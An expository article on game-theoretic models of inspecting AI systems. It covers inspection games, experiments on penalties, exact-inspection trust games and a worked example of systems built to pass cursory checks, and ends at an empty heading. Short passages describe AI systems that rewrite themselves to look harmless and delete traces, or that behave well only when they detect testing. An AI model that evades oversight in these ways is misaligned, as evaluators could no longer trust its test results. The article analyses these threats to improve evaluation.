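# Game theory of evaluating an AI whose developer chooses which system is inspected

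## The developer, the evaluator and the inspection game

People who want to rely on an AI system can usually examine it first, by running it on test tasks or paying someone to read its code. The company that supplies the system knows this when it chooses which system to supply. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It can be used to work out what the company will supply and how much examination its customers should pay for.

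A hotel is considering whether to let an AI system order its supplies. The company selling the system could build a version that looks for the best price, or one that earns the company more by steering some orders towards wholesalers who pay it a commission. The two versions look alike in a sales demonstration. The hotel can hire a consultant to check for steering by running the system on a few hundred sample orders, but if the company is honest, the consultant's fee buys only reassurance. The company has reason to build the steering version if it expects the hotel to skip this check, but not if it expects the hotel to hire the consultant.

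Here the company is the *developer*, which chooses which AI system to supply. The hotel is the *evaluator*, which may inspect the system and then decides whether to rely on it. *Inspection* means any costly way to learn how the system will behave, and the *inspection cost* is what the evaluator pays for one. Several parties may share the evaluator's role: a government may require the inspection, an outside firm may carry it out, and customers may be affected by the result. The basic models treat these parties as one player, which is convenient but leaves out any conflict among them.

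### Who is playing against whom

With a system like this one, the hotel's strategic opponent is the company that shipped it rather than the AI. The system arrives with a fixed policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation, possibly with some chance built in (it might steer one order in fifty, at random). A fixed policy does not react to the hotel's plans. Somebody at the company did that earlier, when deciding which policy to ship. However closely the consultant studies the system, they cannot see why the company chose it.

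How much this matters depends on who anticipates the inspection. Sometimes nobody does. A researcher who trains an image classifier and measures its accuracy on labelled photographs before using it has no opponent, so there is no game. The researcher only has to decide whether what the test might reveal is worth the cost of running it, which economists call a value-of-information problem.

A developer that anticipates the inspection can choose its system accordingly. If it expects a cursory inspection, it can supply a system whose misbehaviour that inspection will miss. Market selection can produce a similar result without any intent by the developer. If customers drop whatever fails their tests, the systems left on the market are those that pass, whether because they behave well or because the tests miss their misbehaviour.

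The AI system itself may also reason about inspection. Much of this problem reduces to the developer's case. If an AI makes its plans unobserved, rewrites itself to look harmless and deletes the traces, it has in effect acted as its own developer, because the evaluator can inspect the rewritten system but not the planning. Someone who can test code written by a language model, but can't see the reasoning that produced it, is in a similar position. The AI's case still differs in that the evaluator may not know whether the system reasons about inspection at all, so a model of the situation has to assign probabilities to the possibilities.

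The subject here is the developer who anticipates inspection and supplies a system that does no strategic reasoning of its own.

### The classic inspection game

Game theorists developed a model for this kind of contest in their arms-control work of the 1960s. Dresher, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. These might be goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test-ban treaty, where any tremor could be an earthquake or a hidden test. Michael Maschler followed in 1966 and 1967 with games in which the inspector's loss need not equal the violator's gain. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define an inspection game as one in which an inspector verifies that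 another party keeps to a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking, and any violation is strategic rather than accidental. The handbook survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), *Inspection games*, also lists applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

The simplest inspection game has two players with two choices each. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, trace it to the political scientist George Tsebelis. In 1989 he used it to argue against the common mistake of treating the chance of getting caught as fixed, like the chance of rain, when it depends on what the police decide to do.

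Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, write the game out with four numbers, each of them part of somebody's *payoff*. A payoff is a number for how well an outcome suits a player, counting everything that the player cares about. The would-be violator gains g from violating and pays a penalty p if an inspection follows. The inspector pays k for an inspection and earns a reward r for catching a violation. In the hotel's case, violating means supplying the system that steers orders, and the penalty might be a lost contract and a damaged name. The reward for a catch is mostly the harm that the hotel avoids. With g = 10, p = 50, k = 2 and r = 20, the payoffs are these:

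| | Evaluator inspects | Evaluator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | developer −40, evaluator 18 | developer 10, evaluator 0 |
| **Developer complies** | developer 0, evaluator −2 | developer 0, evaluator 0 |

The game requires p to exceed g and r to exceed k. If p were smaller than g, violating would be worthwhile even if inspection were certain, and if r were smaller than k, nobody would ever inspect. The game also assumes that an inspection always finds any violation, which is more plausible for missile silos than for software.

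A *strategy* is a player's plan for how to act, and a *pure strategy* always picks the same action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. No pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium here. If the developer always complies, the evaluator saves 2 by not inspecting. If the evaluator never inspects, the developer gains 10 by violating. The evaluator then gains 18 by inspecting, and if inspection is certain, the developer goes back to complying. Rauhut and Junker compare this to a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the ball goes to and the kicker wants the opposite, so each can exploit a predictable opponent.

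The way out is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made by chance with set probabilities. Call the probability of a violation s and the probability of an inspection c. If the evaluator inspects, it pays k for certain and collects r with probability s, so an inspection is worth s × r − k on average. Whenever that is above zero the evaluator should always inspect, and whenever it is below zero it should never do so. It will only mix if the value is exactly zero, which means

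s = k/r = 2/20 = 10%.

The developer's side works the same way. A violation brings in g and costs p with probability c, so it is worth g − c × p on average, and the developer will only mix if that comes to zero:

c = g/p = 10/50 = 20%.

These two rates form the game's only Nash equilibrium. Few companies choose at random which product to ship, so the 10% is easier to interpret as the share of developers in a market who violate, or as the probability that a well-informed evaluator should assign to a violation.

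Oddly, the formula for the violation rate contains only the evaluator's payoffs, and the formula for the inspection rate contains only the developer's. If the penalty doubled from 50 to 100 and evaluators still inspected 20% of the time, a violation would lose the developer 10 on average, so violations would stop. Inspections would then catch nobody, and evaluators would cut back until violating was just worth the risk again, which happens at an inspection rate of 10/100, or 10%. The violation rate would still be 2/20, so the only effect of the harsher penalty would be to halve inspections and save the evaluators money.

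The violation rate falls when inspections become cheaper or catching a violation becomes more valuable. Halving the inspection cost to 1 lowers the violation rate to 5%, with inspections just as frequent as before. Taken at face value, this implies that anyone who wants honest AI systems on the market should spend money on making inspection tools cheaper and leave the fines unchanged.

The same trade-off appears in AI training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a solver that answers questions together with an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for closer checking. At the mixed equilibrium of their game, the share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. If the auditor gets no extra penalty for a false alarm, that share equals the cost of an audit divided by the reward for a catch. This is the same k/r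 as before, although both players are models in training and no company chooses what to ship. The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate.

All of this assumes that each side picks its strategy without seeing the other's. A *commitment* is a strategy that one player announces in advance and cannot change, so the other player responds to it. If the evaluator committed to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, this developer would have no reason to violate. The classic game also doesn't let the evaluator reject the system. Later models add that option by building on the *trust game*, in which the evaluator chooses whether to rely on the system and the developer gains most by betraying that reliance.

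### Do people behave this way?

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the claim about penalties by letting people steal real money from each other. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports on 196 subjects, and Rauhut and Junker describe the procedure in detail. Students at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. A computer then assigned half of them to be potential thieves and half to be inspectors for all 30 rounds. Each round, it shuffled them into new groups of two thieves and two inspectors. A thief could take money from the other thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector was assigned one thief and could pay 5 points to find out whether that thief had stolen, receiving 10 points if so. The penalty for a thief who was caught was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. Half of the sessions started with the lower penalty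 and half with the higher one.

With these numbers, theft should stay at k/r = 50% whatever the penalty. Inspection should fall from 83% (5/6) to 20% (5/25) as the penalty rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the single-round averages.

| | Theft, equilibrium | Theft, observed | Inspection, equilibrium | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
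| Penalty 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Penalty 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Penalty 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

So harsher penalties did reduce theft. In *Crime and Punishment*, an early analysis of the same data, Rauhut (2006) estimated that they reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. In equilibrium, theft would not have changed and inspection would have fallen by 63 points.

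The inspectors changed their inspection rate in the right direction but by far too little, which explains most of the other results. A theft earned 2 points on average when the penalty was 6 and inspectors checked about half the time, but lost almost 4 when the penalty was 25 and they checked 35% of the time. Thieves who stole less under the high penalty were therefore responding sensibly to the inspectors they faced. The inspectors had little money at stake. At the exchange rates in Rauhut's slides, an inspection cost ten cents, while the high penalty cost a thief €2.50.

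Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap to limits on reasoning, and they test two kinds of limit in computer simulations of the same game. In one, players misjudge how often the other side acts. In the other, random noise disturbs the whole decision. With no noise, both versions reproduce the equilibrium rates on average. When noise makes up about half of the decision, the second version produces rates close to the students'. This fit is only suggestive, because this kind of noise pulls every rate towards 50%, and they acknowledge that their results depend on their choice of noise.

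The version with misjudged frequencies is more useful for the AI case. Suppose a developer knows nothing about how often evaluators inspect, treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and violates whenever its guess falls below g/p. With g = 10, it violates 20% of the time at a penalty of 50 and 10% of the time at a penalty of 100. Doubling the penalty therefore halves this developer's violations, as common sense suggests. The paradox arises only when the violator knows, or has learned, how inspectors respond.

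In a later experiment with 200 subjects, Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied the inspectors' reward instead of the thieves' penalty. In equilibrium, a larger reward should reduce theft and leave the amount of inspection unchanged. Theft fell as predicted, but inspection also rose. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponent's. These results fit the advice to make inspection more rewarding better than they fit the claim that penalties are useless.

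*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), a newer experiment, examines the beliefs behind the paradox. Its 675 participants played in groups of three, each group holding 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. One player could take the points. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of detecting a theft, from 25% to 85%, paying more for a higher chance. The first player saw the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection. When a participant had deliberately set the penalty, enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties, the reverse of the classic result. When a computer had drawn the penalty at random, detection did not vary with it. Players took the points less often at each of the higher penalties than at the lowest.

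This game tests one step in the paradox's reasoning, that a violator who sees a higher penalty will expect less inspection. Friehe and colleagues asked the takers directly, and about a third expected detection to fall as the penalty rose, another third expected it to rise, and the rest saw no link or no clear pattern. The game does not test k/r, because enforcers earned nothing for a catch. Participants who chose the penalty themselves hardly ever picked the highest level.

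It is hard to say how far these results carry over to a company selling AI. A company has more at stake than a student playing for a few euros, and it can pay people to study its evaluators' habits, so its behaviour should be closer to the equilibrium. But if evaluators keep those habits private, the company may have little to study, and a higher penalty should then still deter it.

### Populations that learn by copying

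Ishikawa and Fontanari claim to resolve the paradox without assuming that people reason badly. They replace the two calculating players with two populations, citizens and inspectors, whose members meet at random and sometimes copy a peer who earned more. Members are more likely to copy a peer when the difference in earnings is larger.

If both populations are infinitely large, the violation and inspection rates circle the equilibrium point forever. When violations are common, inspection is worthwhile and spreads. Violations then fall until inspection is no longer worthwhile and stops spreading, and violations return. The average violation rate over a full cycle is exactly k/r, so penalties still don't affect it.

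In a finite population, chance can push the process off its circle. Eventually one behaviour dies out, and it can't come back because everybody only copies others. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors for each setting and recorded how often violation was the behaviour that vanished. It nearly always vanished when the penalty was very high, because the circle then passes so close to zero violations that a small chance fluctuation can eliminate them. It also vanished when the penalty barely exceeded the gain, because the circle then passes close to the point where every inspector inspects. Once no idle inspector is left to copy, all inspectors keep inspecting and violation eventually dies out. At penalties in between, violation often took over the whole population.

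This restores a role for penalties, but the result looks fragile. Extinction is permanent only because nobody in the model ever tries anything new, and one experimenting developer would restart the cycle. The success of high penalties also depends on how the model scales the speed of learning. It divides every chance of copying by the largest payoff difference in the game, so a heavier fine on citizens makes inspectors learn more slowly, which would not obviously happen outside the model. The effect also disappears when inspectors are very scarce. The penalty and the gain then again have no effect on the outcome, which depends on the starting level of violations. Violations die out if they start above k/r, but if they start below it, the few inspectors soon stop inspecting for good and violation spreads to everyone.

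The circling seems more robust than the extinctions, and Agarwal and colleagues encounter a similar problem with their solver and auditor. Models that learn in small steps do not generally converge to their mixed equilibrium, so they add a controller that keeps changing both models' rewards during training. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52%. The method depends on setting both sides' payoffs. A customer dealing with a separate company mostly can't do that, and has to rely on its own choices about when and how to inspect.

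## A customer who can pay to learn exactly what the system will do

In the classic inspection game, the evaluator cannot reject the system, and the penalty for a violation has to come from outside the game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a customer who can refuse to deal and can pay to learn exactly what the system will do before deciding.

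The main example concerns a saver with $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the company supplies a system that cooperates, she and the company split a profit of $50,000. But the company could supply a system that defects, faking a malfunction while it moves the full $150,000 to the company. The saver can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage. She then learns whether the system cooperates or defects.

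The saver is the evaluator and the company is the developer. After an inspection there is only one sensible thing to do, which is to trust a cooperating system and walk away from a defecting one. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Developer supplies a cooperating system | Developer supplies a defecting system |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator trusts blindly** | evaluator 25, developer 25 | evaluator −100, developer 150 |
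| **Evaluator walks away** | evaluator 0, developer 0 | evaluator 0, developer 0 |
| **Evaluator inspects** | evaluator 18, developer 25 | evaluator −7, developer 0 |

This is *exact inspection*, because it reveals the exact action the system will take, even if the system chooses at random. The model also assumes that the system either doesn't learn of the inspection or can't react to it.

### Two ways for the game to settle

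Without the bottom row, there is no deal. If there were any chance of the evaluator trusting, the developer would earn more by defecting (150 instead of 25), so the evaluator would do better to walk away. Both end up with nothing, although an honest deal would have earned them 25 each.

The evaluator may still walk away even when she can inspect. Let d be the probability that the developer supplies a defecting system. Inspecting earns her 25 whenever the system cooperates, minus the fee of 7, for an average of 25(1 − d) − 7. That is negative once d exceeds 72%, and trusting without inspecting is then far worse. An evaluator who expects d to be that high therefore walks away without inspecting. The developer then earns nothing whichever system it supplies, so it has no reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium in which both players earn zero, referred to here as the walk-away equilibrium.

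If the developer always cooperated, the evaluator could save the 7 by trusting blindly instead of inspecting. So, as in the classic game, there is no equilibrium in which the evaluator always inspects and the developer always cooperates, and both have to mix their strategies.

Let q be the probability that the evaluator inspects, and suppose that she trusts blindly the rest of the time. A cooperating system earns the developer 25 either way. A defecting one earns it 150 if she doesn't inspect and nothing if she does. The developer will only mix if the two are worth the same:

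150 × (1 − q) = 25, so q = 5/6.

The evaluator will only mix if blind trust and inspection are worth the same to her. Blind trust earns 25(1 − d) − 100d, and inspection earns 25(1 − d) − 7, so

100d = 7, which means d = 7%.

The developer then earns 25 and the evaluator earns 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25. The evaluator would earn nothing by walking away, so neither player gains by deviating. This is the inspection equilibrium, and both players prefer it to the walk-away equilibrium.

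These are the classic game's formulas with new numbers. Defecting gains the developer 125 over cooperating if the evaluator doesn't inspect, and an inspection takes away 150, so the inspection rate is g/p = 125/150. An inspection costs 7 and saves the evaluator 100 whenever it catches a defecting system, so the violation rate is k/r = 7/100. Unlike in the classic game, nobody has to impose a penalty, because a developer caught defecting loses the deal.

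The evaluator still earns 8.75 less than the 25 she would get if she could rely on the developer. Most of the shortfall, 5.83, is inspection fees. Another 1.46 comes from deals that fall through because she catches a defecting system, and a further 1.46 from the roughly one deal in 86 where she trusts such a system without inspecting it. The developer gains nothing overall from its occasional thefts, because the deals it loses exactly offset what it takes.

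### Cheaper inspection, but no more of it

We can let the inspection cost vary and call it c, as Kovařík and colleagues do (it was k in the classic game). The same calculation gives a defection rate of c/100 and an evaluator's payoff of 25 − 1.25c. The developer's condition doesn't contain c, so the inspection rate stays at 5/6.

| Inspection cost | Defection rate | Inspection rate | Evaluator earns | Developer earns |
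|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 5/6 | 1.25 | 25 |
| above 20 | no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the classic game, cheaper inspection makes developers more honest but doesn't change how often evaluators inspect. If the cost fell from 7 to 1, every evaluator would inspect at first, but developers would then defect less. Once the defection rate fell to 1%, an inspection would again be worth exactly what it costs, and the inspection rate would return to 5/6.

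The cut-off at 20 comes from how much the evaluator can learn. The *value of information* is the difference between what she earns on average if she knows the system's action before deciding and the most she can earn without knowing it. In symbols,

VoI = Σ π(b) × max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) × u(a, b),

where π(b) is the probability that the developer supplies system b and u(a, b) is the evaluator's payoff from responding to it with action a. Both sums run over b, and both maxima are over a. The maximum sits inside the first sum because an informed evaluator can pick a different action for each system. In the saver's game, an informed evaluator earns 25(1 − d). An uninformed one earns either 25 − 125d by trusting or 0 by walking away, and she switches from one to the other at d = 20%. So the value of information is 100d up to that point and 25(1 − d) beyond it. It peaks at 20, when she is least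 sure what to do, and nobody would pay more than that to inspect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove in general that VoI = c in any equilibrium where the evaluator inspects sometimes but not always. They also show that the straight lines in the table are typical. Any game of this kind has a finite number of *breakpoints*, costs at which the set of equilibria changes qualitatively (0 and 20 in the saver's game). Between two breakpoints, each equilibrium continues as c changes, with the evaluator's strategy constant and the developer's probabilities changing linearly in c. An equilibrium of the original game, without inspection, remains an equilibrium when inspection is added if and only if c is at least the value of information in it.

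In the table, the developer has an incentive to publish enough code to bring an inspection cost of 30 below 20, because there is no deal at 30 but there is one below 20. It gains nothing from lowering the cost further, from 19 to 1, even though that would raise the evaluator's payoff from 1.25 to 23.75. On these numbers, evaluators or public bodies would have to pay for most of the improvement in inspection tools.

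### Which games inspection improves

The saver's game belongs to a wider class that Kovařík and colleagues call *generalised trust games*. A game is in this class if letting the developer publicly commit to one action before the evaluator responds would make both players strictly better off in every equilibrium than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. In these games, the players miss the better outcome only because the evaluator can't trust the developer. In the saver's game, a developer that could commit would choose to cooperate, and both players would earn 25 instead of 0.

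The main positive result is that, in all such games, every sufficiently low inspection cost c above zero allows an equilibrium in which the evaluator inspects with positive probability and both players earn strictly more than in any equilibrium of the original game. The proof requires that the developer doesn't care which response the evaluator picks when several are equally good for her. In the simplest case, the developer plays its best commitment with probability 1 − αc and a profitable deviation with probability αc, where the constant α depends on the payoffs and is 1/100 in the saver's game. As c approaches zero, so does the probability of a deviation, and the payoffs approach what the players would earn if the developer could bind itself.

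The theorem guarantees that a better equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. The saver and the company can stay stuck at zero for any positive inspection cost, although the evaluator must be more pessimistic as inspection gets cheaper. At a cost of 7, she must put the probability of a defecting system at 72% or more, and at a cost of 1, at 96% or more. The walk-away equilibrium disappears only if somebody pays the evaluator more than the inspection costs her, because she then always inspects.

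Outside this class there is no simple rule. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether inspection adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium they already had, so no known method can answer the question in reasonable time for every large game. They also construct games with n actions per player and at least 2ⁿ breakpoints. But if a game has no coincidental ties between payoffs and inspection is cheap, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

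### Games that inspection makes worse

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the option to inspect never leaves the evaluator worse off or the developer better off. In one of the paper's examples, each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the developer pays the evaluator 1, and otherwise the evaluator pays the developer 1. With N = 10 and no inspection, the evaluator loses 0.8 per round on average. With free inspection, she wins every time. A criminal who writes malware is in the developer's position in such a game, and so has no reason to send the source code to antivirus companies.

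It is less obvious how the ability to inspect could hurt the evaluator herself, but it can. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a small game that has no story attached:

| | Developer plays left | Developer plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator plays up** | evaluator 0, developer 3 | evaluator 1, developer 2 |
| **Evaluator plays down** | evaluator 2, developer 1 | evaluator 0, developer 0 |

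Without inspection, left is better for the developer whatever the evaluator does. She knows this and plays down, so she earns 2 and the developer earns 1. If she can look first and sees the developer play right, her best response is up, which gives the developer 2 instead of 1. A developer that expects her to look can therefore play right, which it would never do unobserved. If inspection costs 0.2, for example, there is an equilibrium in which the developer plays right 90% of the time, the evaluator inspects half the time, and she earns 0.9 instead of 2. The original equilibrium also survives, but it disappears if somebody subsidises inspection enough to make her always look. An evaluator in a game like this might therefore be wise to decline a developer's offer of full access.

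Inspection can also harm both sides if cooperation depends on the developer keeping a secret. Suppose the evaluator proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The developer puts its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the evaluator guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and the developer with −10, but if she guesses wrong, she goes to prison and loses 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she won't try, and the business goes ahead. If she can cheaply inspect the developer's choices, however, she will read the password and take the money. The developer foresees this and turns the proposal down, so neither earns the 100. Real AI systems may contain trade secrets or customers' data, so a developer could refuse a thorough inspection even if it has no misbehaviour to hide.

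In some games, an intermediate inspection cost is best. Kovařík and colleagues let the developer choose between a joint project like this one and a guessing game rigged so that the evaluator loses 150 unless she inspects. If inspection is free, she will use it to steal from the joint project, so the developer stays away. If inspection costs too much, she stays away for fear of the rigged game. At a cost of 101, inspecting is worthwhile to avoid losing 150 in the rigged game, but not to steal an extra 100 from the joint project. In equilibrium, she inspects a quarter of the time, and the two earn about 100 and 75.

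The analysis so far treats the cost of inspection as given. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, point out that the developer can influence this cost by obscuring the system's design or making it easy to understand. This somewhat weakens the password example, because a developer who would lose from cheap inspection can make it expensive. It doesn't help in the game of left and right, where the developer is the one who gains from cheap inspection and so has no reason to make it expensive.

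### Promising to inspect

So far the evaluator has decided whether to inspect without being able to commit in advance. The payoffs of the saver's game also determine what she would gain by making a binding promise, although Kovařík and colleagues do not work out this case in the 2023 paper.

Suppose that she announces an inspection rate q, and that she will trust blindly the rest of the time. A defecting system then earns the developer 150 × (1 − q), and a cooperating one earns it 25. If q is even slightly above 5/6, the developer always cooperates. The evaluator collects 25 every time and pays for an inspection in just over five cases out of six, so she earns almost

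25 − 7 × 5/6 = 19.17.

If she promised to inspect every time, she would earn 25 − 7 = 18, compared with 16.25 without a promise. The promise would raise her inspection rate only from 5/6 to 1. She would gain because the developer would stop defecting, which would save her the 1.46 she was losing to caught defections and the 1.46 she was losing to uncaught ones.

| Inspection cost | Evaluator earns without commitment | Committed to just over 5/6 | Committed to always inspecting |
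|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.75 | 24.17 | 24 |
| 7 | 16.25 | 19.17 | 18 |
| 15 | 6.25 | 12.50 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 8.33 | 5 |
| 25 | 0 (no deal) | 4.17 | 0 |

Commitment is worth a lot when inspection is expensive, but little when it is cheap. It also makes deals possible at inspection costs between 20 and 30, where the evaluator would otherwise walk away. It removes the walk-away equilibrium because a developer that believes the commitment has only one best response.

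Fining the developer helps the evaluator much more if she can commit to an inspection rate. Suppose a court fines the developer 100 whenever an inspection catches a defecting system. Without commitment, the fine doesn't reduce defection, as in the classic game. The inspection rate drops from 5/6 to 1/2, the defection rate stays at 7%, and the evaluator still earns 16.25. With commitment, she can promise to inspect just over half the time, which is enough to keep the developer honest, and her payoff rises to 25 − 3.5 = 21.5.

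### Keeping the promise

The evaluator has to decide whether to keep her promise after the developer has chosen its system. If the developer believed her, that system cooperates, so an inspection would cost her 7 and only confirm what she already expected. A hotel that has received three clean reports from its consultant will likewise wonder whether to pay for a fourth. If the developer foresees that she will skip the inspection to save money, it has no reason to believe her promise, and the defection rate returns to 7%.

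A promised inspection rate is also hard to verify. A developer that deals with a saver only once sees either an inspection or no inspection, and neither outcome proves that she meant to inspect five times out of six.

She can solve both problems by paying the programmer a nonrefundable 7 in advance and showing the developer the receipt. She then saves nothing by skipping the inspection. With the inspection certain to happen, she earns 18, which is 1.17 less than at the ideal inspection rate but 1.75 more than without a commitment. To get the remaining 1.17, she would need a lottery that the developer trusts, perhaps one that an outside body runs in public for many customers at once.

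However, a receipt shows only that someone paid for an inspection, not that the inspection was thorough. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues note that even an evaluator whom the developer pays to inspect will be tempted to do less than a full inspection and keep the money saved. A programmer who has already been paid and expects to find nothing faces the same temptation.

A regulator could also change the evaluator's incentives by requiring every saver to inspect and fining those who don't. Any fine above 7 would be enough, as long as the regulator can tell who has inspected. To deter the developer directly, without any inspection, the regulator would need a fine above 125 for each theft. It would also have to prove that what looked like a malfunction was theft, which is much harder than proving that an inspection report is missing.

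Subsidies work too, even if the evaluator remains free to skip the inspection. If the regulator pays 6 of the inspection's cost of 7, the evaluator pays only 1 and the defection rate falls to 1%. She still inspects 5/6 of the time, so the subsidy costs the regulator an average of 5 per deal, while her payoff rises by 7.5. The regulator has to make sure the inspections are real, or it will encourage cheap ones done only to claim the subsidy.

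Other arrangements could establish trust in the saver's game without inspection. The company could deposit a bond of more than $125,000 that it forfeits if the money disappears. The prospect of future business could also keep the company honest. If it expects the saver to leave for good after a theft, and the chance of another deal after each one is at least 5/6, then honesty earns it on average at least 6 × $25,000 = $150,000 in total, as much as it could steal. But many companies can't tie up enough money for the bond, and many customers buy only once.

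Inspection reduces how much of these things the players need. A bond requires the developer to give up control of 125, while a promise to inspect requires the evaluator to resist a temptation of only 7. Partial substitutes can also be combined. If the chance of another deal is only one half, future business alone is not enough to keep the developer honest, since honesty earns it 50 in total and theft earns it 150. Future business is enough if the evaluator also inspects at least two thirds of the time, because inspecting at that rate lowers the average gain from theft to 50. She still has to make that rate credible, but it is lower than the 5/6 she would need for a single deal.

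This is a fairer test of inspection than the equilibrium without commitment, where inspection leaves the evaluator at 16.25 and the developer still cheats occasionally. In practice nobody has to rely on inspection alone, so inspection is useful if it lowers the cost of a good outcome, and in the saver's game it lowers that cost a lot.

### What exact inspection takes for granted

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 model makes strong assumptions. The programmer learns the system's precise action, even if the system chooses it at random. This matters because the 2024 paper shows, in a similar trust game, that inspection stops helping if it reveals only the probability of each action. The system the programmer inspects must also be the one the saver ends up using, whereas a real company might hand over fake code or change the system afterwards.

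They also assume that once the evaluator sees the result of an inspection, she does whatever is best for her at that point. She can't credibly threaten to reject a system that is slightly worse than promised, because after seeing it she would rather accept it than go without. This assumption is harmless when every system is either honest or a thief. With systems in between, she might need to commit to a standard as well as to an inspection.

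The system must also be unable to tell an inspection from real use, which they expect to become harder to ensure as situations grow more complicated and AI systems more capable. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a strategic system that can tell the difference and cares only about what happens in real use. It behaves well in every test, so the tests provide no evidence of how it will behave in real use.

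This game, like the classic one, assumes that inspection never misses anything, which is probably the assumption furthest from practice. An evaluator may not recognise harm when it occurs. A programmer paid $7,000 might well notice code that empties the account, but not code that takes slightly too large a fee on every hundredth trade.

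## A system built to pass a cursory check but not a thorough one

A developer that expects the saver's programmer to give the code only a quick look has a reason to skim a little from the saver's trades instead of emptying her account.

The example below adds this option to the saver's game. Its numbers are invented for illustration, but the method is the same as before.

### Two bad systems and two checks

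The developer now has three systems to choose from. The good one earns each party 25 (in thousands of dollars), and the blatantly bad one empties the account, as before. The subtly bad one skims from the trades. If the saver relies on it, the developer gets 100 and she loses 60. Their combined payoff is 10 lower than with either of the other systems, because the needless trades that hide the skimming cost money.

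The saver can choose between two inspections. A *cursory check* costs 2 and catches only the blatantly bad system. A *thorough check* costs 7 and catches both bad systems. She rejects any system that fails the check and relies on any that passes.

| | Good system | Blatantly bad system | Subtly bad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator trusts blindly** | evaluator 25, developer 25 | evaluator −100, developer 150 | evaluator −60, developer 100 |
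| **Cursory check** | evaluator 23, developer 25 | evaluator −2, developer 0 | evaluator −62, developer 100 |
| **Thorough check** | evaluator 18, developer 25 | evaluator −7, developer 0 | evaluator −7, developer 0 |
| **Evaluator walks away** | evaluator 0, developer 0 | evaluator 0, developer 0 | evaluator 0, developer 0 |

She could also start with the cursory check and order the thorough one only if nothing turns up. More than two in seven systems would have to be blatantly bad for this to be cheaper than going straight to the thorough check, and the share turns out to be much lower.

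As in the simpler game, each side mixes its choices so that the other side is indifferent. Let x be the probability that the evaluator trusts blindly, y the probability of a cursory check and z the probability of a thorough one. A blatantly bad system pays only if she trusts blindly, so the developer is indifferent between it and a good system when

150x = 25, so x = 1/6.

A subtly bad system also pays after a cursory check, so the developer is indifferent between it and a good system when

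100(x + y) = 25, so x + y = 1/4 and y = 1/12.

The remaining 3/4 is the probability of a thorough check.

Now let b be the share of blatantly bad systems and s the share of subtly bad ones. Compared with blind trust, a cursory check costs 2 and saves 100 whenever the system is blatantly bad, so the evaluator is indifferent between the two when

100b = 2, so b = 2%.

Moving up from the cursory check to the thorough one costs another 5 and saves 60 whenever the system is subtly bad:

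60s = 5, so s = 8.3%.

That leaves 89.7% of systems good, and the evaluator earns 25 × 0.897 − 7 = 15.42. The walk-away equilibrium still exists, but this is the only one in which the evaluator and the developer do business.

Without the cursory check, the developer would have no reason to use the subtly bad system. The evaluator would trust blindly one time in six, so a subtly bad system would earn only 100/6 = 16.67, less than a good system would. The outcome would be the familiar 7% blatantly bad systems and a payoff of 16.25.

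| | Thorough check only | Both checks available |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly bad systems | 7% | 2% |
| Subtly bad systems | 0% | 8.3% |
| Blind trust | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Cursory check | not available | 1/12 |
| Thorough check | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Bad systems that the evaluator accepts | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Evaluator earns | 16.25 | 15.42 |
| Developer earns | 25 | 25 |

The cheap check makes the evaluator worse off, and she accepts bad systems about twice as often. She saves 0.42 on inspection fees but loses 0.83 because fewer systems are good, and another 0.42 because the bad systems she accepts do more harm in total.

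### Why the cheap check does harm

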